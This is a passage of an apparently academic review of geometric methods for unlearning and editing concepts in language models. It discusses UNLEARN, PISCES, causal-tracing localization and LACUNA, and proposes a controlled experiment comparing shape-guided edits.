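UNLEARN, a method that Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested on Llama 2 70B, works on subspaces of the weights. It removes a whole task, such as answering questions about stories, in three steps:

1. Start from random weights and train the network on the task, one layer at a time. Each trained matrix has a rank of at most 16, so it represents the task with few directions.
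2. Do the same for a similar task that the model should keep. Take each singular vector of the first matrix, which is one of the main directions in which the matrix acts, and subtract its projections onto the singular vectors of the second.
3. Rebuild the first matrix from what remains and subtract it from the original model's weights.

Suppose the unwanted task has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the task to keep has the direction (1, 0). The projection of the first onto the second is (0.6, 0), which leaves only (0, 0.8) to remove. If the unwanted task also had the direction (1, 0), there would be nothing left to remove.

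Lizzo and Heck ran the method with and without the separation in step 2. The table pairs story questions with search-engine questions, and math word problems with plain arithmetic.

| Task to remove | Its score: original | Without separation | With separation | Similar task's score: original | Without separation | With separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
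| Search questions | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Word problems | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

When the researchers removed the model's ability to answer story questions, separation preserved most of its ability to answer search questions, and the model forgot almost as much as it did without separation. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the correct answers less likely, made it forget slightly more but reduced the score on search questions to 0.42. The versions with and without separation differ only in a geometric step, so comparing them gives good support for the idea behind the dissertation's Task C, where Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny proposes making one change orthogonal to another.

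The method failed on arithmetic, where the model kept most of its score. Lizzo and Heck suggest that the subspace for arithmetic lies inside the one for word problems, so protecting word problems protects arithmetic too. Concepts could have the same problem. If everything the model uses for "bird" also lies in the subspace for "animal", protecting "animal" leaves nothing to remove. The polytope account is more encouraging because it describes each narrower concept as a step at a right angle to the broader one, but only for the output-word vectors.

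Networks trained from different random starts can arrange the same information along different internal directions, and Lizzo and Heck do not explain why directions learned from random weights should match those in the pretrained model. They also did not compare the task's subspace with a random one of the same rank, or retrain the edited model to see whether the task came back. An edit to "bird" would need to protect many sibling concepts, but Lizzo and Heck protect several tasks by adding the matrices together, which could cancel directions that the tasks use in opposite ways.

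Changing the rank made little difference. Removing story questions with a rank of 1 left scores of 0.17 on story questions and 0.60 on search questions, close to the results for rank 16. A task may therefore need only a few directions in each matrix, though the evidence is from question-answering tasks, not concepts.

A later paper, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), applies UNLEARN to facts in several languages, treating the part that languages share and the part specific to each as separate targets. It also makes the amount of separation adjustable:

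W′ = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T

Here W is the original weight matrix, T is the task's matrix before separation and T′ is the task's matrix after separation. Setting α to 1 fully protects the related task, while setting it to 0 removes everything the two tasks share. For a concept inside a broader one, α would control how much of the broader concept the edit removes.

### PISCES and the directions inside an MLP

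PISCES removes concepts instead of tasks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues start from the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The vectors v are rows of a weight matrix, and the coefficients a depend on the text. A single vector often serves several concepts, so deleting it would cause off-target effects. PISCES therefore edits parts of vectors:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder to break MLP vectors into features, each with its own direction.
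2. Find the features that most promote or suppress words related to the concept, using the unembedding vectors, and check them by hand.
3. Select the MLP vectors in which these features are strong.
4. Replace the strength of each chosen feature with a negative number, rebuild the vectors and put them back in the model.

Suppose a vector contains 3 units of a bird feature and 2 units of a music feature, and the bird feature's highest strength in any vector is 4. At a typical setting, the method would change the bird feature to −4 and leave the music feature at 2. The edited vector would then make bird words less likely whenever it is active. There is no reason to expect this in a model that had never learned about birds, so the edit suppresses the concept more than it reproduces ignorance of it.

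Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the method on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium. They asked 50 open questions about each, along with questions on similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. Then they fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept, excluding any text that contained the answers, and asked the questions again. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's.

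| | Gemma-2-2B: concept | Similar topics | Concept after retraining | Llama-3.1-8B: concept | Similar topics | Concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16 | 38 | 52 | 25 | 59 | 101 |
| AlphaEdit | 25 | 40 | 80 | 74 | 77 | 102 |
| ELM | 15 | 54 | 85 | 21 | 71 | 103 |
| RMU | 22 | 77 | 79 | 8 | 87 | 93 |
| PISCES | 14 | 84 | 52 | 8 | 88 | 65 |

Before retraining, PISCES and RMU performed almost equally on Llama. RMU is a fine-tuning method that works on hidden activations. After retraining, accuracy returned to 93% with RMU but only 65% with PISCES. Even so, the model edited with PISCES regained about 63% of the accuracy it had lost. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted retraining as well as PISCES did, but it had reduced the model's general knowledge to 57% of its original level. Low accuracy after retraining can therefore come from damage to the model rather than from removing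 the right knowledge.

AlphaEdit confines each edit to directions that should leave a chosen set of other facts unchanged, yet on Gemma it preserved only 40% of the knowledge of similar topics. It edits facts one at a time, which may suit whole concepts poorly. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about geometric methods, because keeping edits at right angles to the chosen facts did not protect related facts in general.

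PISCES also offers some evidence that an edit's success can be predicted from how well the features match the concept. The paper rated whether each feature matched the target concept or something broader, such as "sports" for "baseball". Concepts with closer matches had lower accuracy after erasure, with a correlation of −0.72. Golf and baseball had closely matching features, while uranium did not. These ratings could be made before an edit, but the paper calculated the correlation afterwards and for only eleven concepts.

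The method can find a concept's features without any text about the concept, though the researchers used validation questions to choose settings. For one concept on Gemma, it needed about a fifth as much computation as RMU. For ten concepts, it needed less than a fiftieth as much, because it can reuse the search through the features. These figures exclude the computation needed to train the sparse autoencoders.

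*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retested PISCES on eight concepts and found a smaller advantage. PISCES reduced accuracy on open questions to 6.5% on Gemma and 5.3% on Llama, compared with 8.2% and 4.8% for RMU, and 2.5% and 5.5% for a third method, CRISP. The settings were tuned on multiple-choice questions, but PISCES works best on open ones because it is designed to stop a model from generating text about a concept.

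PISCES uses directions, not a polytope or any other bounded shape. It can only erase a concept that the sparse autoencoder has learned as a feature, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that matching features to output words is less reliable in early layers. Because their comparison changes the whole editing method at once, it can't show that the features caused the improvement. To test that, one would have to rerun PISCES with the same number of unrelated features and equally large changes.

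### Location as a warning about shape

Research on where models store facts has already faced this problem. Many researchers assumed that finding the layer that stores a fact would show where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could recall.

The researchers located each fact with causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduced it to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Layers that restored more of it supposedly contained more information about the fact.

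Next, they used ROME to give each fact a false answer, editing each of nine layers separately. They measured how close each edit came to making the false answer certain, then tested what best predicted an edit's success.

| Information used for the prediction | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edited | 94.7% |
| Causal tracing | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing which layer had been important for a particular fact was almost useless for choosing where to edit it. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with stronger causal tracing effects had slightly worse edits, with a correlation of −0.13. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening facts, using four editing methods. Causal tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in edit success.

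Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. However, the conclusion also held when the researchers scored the edits on paraphrased prompts and on similar subjects, so the ceiling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from several others, which would mean that a fact can be changed somewhere other than where the model stores it.

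This does not carry over directly to shape. Causal tracing identifies one of GPT-J's 28 layers, while a concept's geometry identifies a few directions among thousands within a layer. A randomly chosen direction will usually have little to do with the concept, so choosing the right direction is more likely to matter than choosing the right layer. ROME itself depends on directions, because it changes how an MLP responds to a particular subject's activation.

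The standard of evidence does carry over. ROME worked well at layer 6, where causal tracing had suggested editing, and this seemed to confirm that tracing was useful. Only edits at other layers showed that it was not. Similarly, a successful edit based on a polytope would show that the polytope helped only if the same edit worked less well with a different shape.

Later studies found that the location of an edit can matter if the edit has to do more than change the model's answer. In three models, Guo and colleagues edited facts about either a random group of athletes or everyone who played a particular sport. They trained the same number of parameters each time, choosing them by causal tracing, at random, or from the layers where the model looks up the athlete's sport. They found these layers by using probes to see where information about the sport began to appear.

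Edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than changing the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. Describing how the model computes the answer was therefore more useful than measuring which layers affected the output.

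It is still uncertain where language models store the facts they learn in ordinary training, so for *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they chose the location themselves. They trained the models on invented people's email addresses, phone numbers and other details, and restricted the training so that each group of people's details could change only that group's 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied three unlearning methods and checked whether the methods changed the weights that stored the details they were meant to remove.

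They measured this as the probability that a method changed a randomly chosen storage weight more than a randomly chosen other weight, where 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although it had suppressed the answers well. A version given the correct weights in advance scored 0.915. After further training on other people's details, this version also leaked fewer email addresses than the existing methods, but the best existing method was just as resistant to leaking phone and licence numbers.

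This supports the idea that knowing the location helps, but the version with the correct weights also used a different training objective. Running that objective with a random set of weights of the same size would isolate the benefit of location. The storage was also artificial. Ordinary training does not confine each person's details to a fixed set of weights, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that natural memories may not be so localised. They also cite 2025 work by Hwiyeong Lee and others, which found, like Hase and colleagues, that success does not causally depend on editing the weights that localisation methods select.

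### A three-way comparison

A direct test of the dissertation's claim would make the same edit with three different sources of geometric information. One suitable form for the edit changes a weight matrix W, in the MLP of a middle layer, to

W + BAᵀ

The edit reads an activation along the columns of A, and B determines what the edit adds in response. If an activation has no component along those columns, the edit doesn't change it. Knowing the shape of "bird" could therefore help us restrict the edit to directions that distinguish birds from other animals.

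Suppose A has six columns and the goal is again to make the model treat birds as cold-blooded. The researchers would train B on the same questions in every version and apply the same penalty for changing answers on other topics.

| Version | Directions that the edit can read |
|---|---|
| Estimated shape | Differences between the average activations of six bird families and the average for all animals |
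| Shuffled labels | The same calculation after shuffling the labels among the animals |
| No shape | Any six directions that training finds |

Every version uses six columns, so the edits are the same size. Otherwise, the version with no shape could change more of the model, and a difference in damage might reflect only the number of dimensions. Shuffling labels only among animals, rather than across the whole vocabulary, keeps what animals have in common and removes what is specific to birds. The researchers should record activations on the kind of question the model will have to answer, because a prompt can override an arrangement the model stored during training.

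All versions also need the same effect on the target, since an edit that barely works will usually do little damage. When Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE, they set a limit on damage and compared how much of the concept remained. Here it is better to compare damage at a fixed success rate. For example, each edit could be strengthened until the model gives the new answer to 80% of questions about the birds used in training. A version that never reaches 80% has failed, and dropping it from the comparison would hide the failure.

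The four meanings of "easier" then give four scores.

| Score | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Examples needed | Fewest birds required to reach 80% success on species left out of training |
| Off-target effects | Changed answers about mammals, animals in general, associated topics such as nests, and unrelated subjects |
| Unseen members | Success on species left out of training, including whole families such as owls |
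| Predictability | Correlation between damage forecast before the edit and damage measured afterwards |

The number of examples has to include the birds used to estimate the shape. Otherwise, the version with the shape would get extra information that isn't counted. A list of birds is still easier to write than questions and answers about them, so the researchers should report the two numbers separately. To test whether the edit lasts, they could train each edited model on text about birds that never mentions body temperature and then repeat the questions.

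One could forecast the edit's damage by measuring how strongly the activations for each kind of animal project onto the edit's directions. If the activations for bats have a larger projection than those for horses, the edit should do more damage to the model's answers about bats. The researchers should record these forecasts before editing and compare them with simpler ones, such as forecasts based on word counts.

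The test would need more than one concept. With eleven, as in the PISCES study, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to pass the usual 5% significance test, while with 30, 0.36 is enough. The researchers should also shuffle the labels many times for each concept. If the real shape were no better than a shuffled one, it would still have a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 shuffled versions.

The results could take several forms, and each would mean something different for the claim.

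| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Estimated shape beats both others | Knowing the shape makes this edit easier on the score in question. |
| Estimated shape beats shuffled labels but equals no shape | The shape is relevant, but ordinary training finds an equally good edit without it. |
| Estimated shape equals shuffled labels, and both beat no shape | Fixing the directions in advance helps, but the concept's shape does not. |
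| All three are equal | The shape makes no difference, as location made almost none to ROME's success. |
| Estimated shape is worse than no shape | The shape describes the activations but is a poor guide to changing them. |

The result could differ between scores. With thousands of training questions, the version with no shape may learn suitable directions anyway, so the estimated shape is most likely to help when there are few examples. Using the shape might also make the edit last longer without changing the immediate damage, similar to what Guo and colleagues found for location.

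The edit depends only on the directions that the six differences span, so any other shape spanning those directions would give the same result. Even if the estimated shape clearly worked better in the test, that would not establish that "bird" is a polytope.
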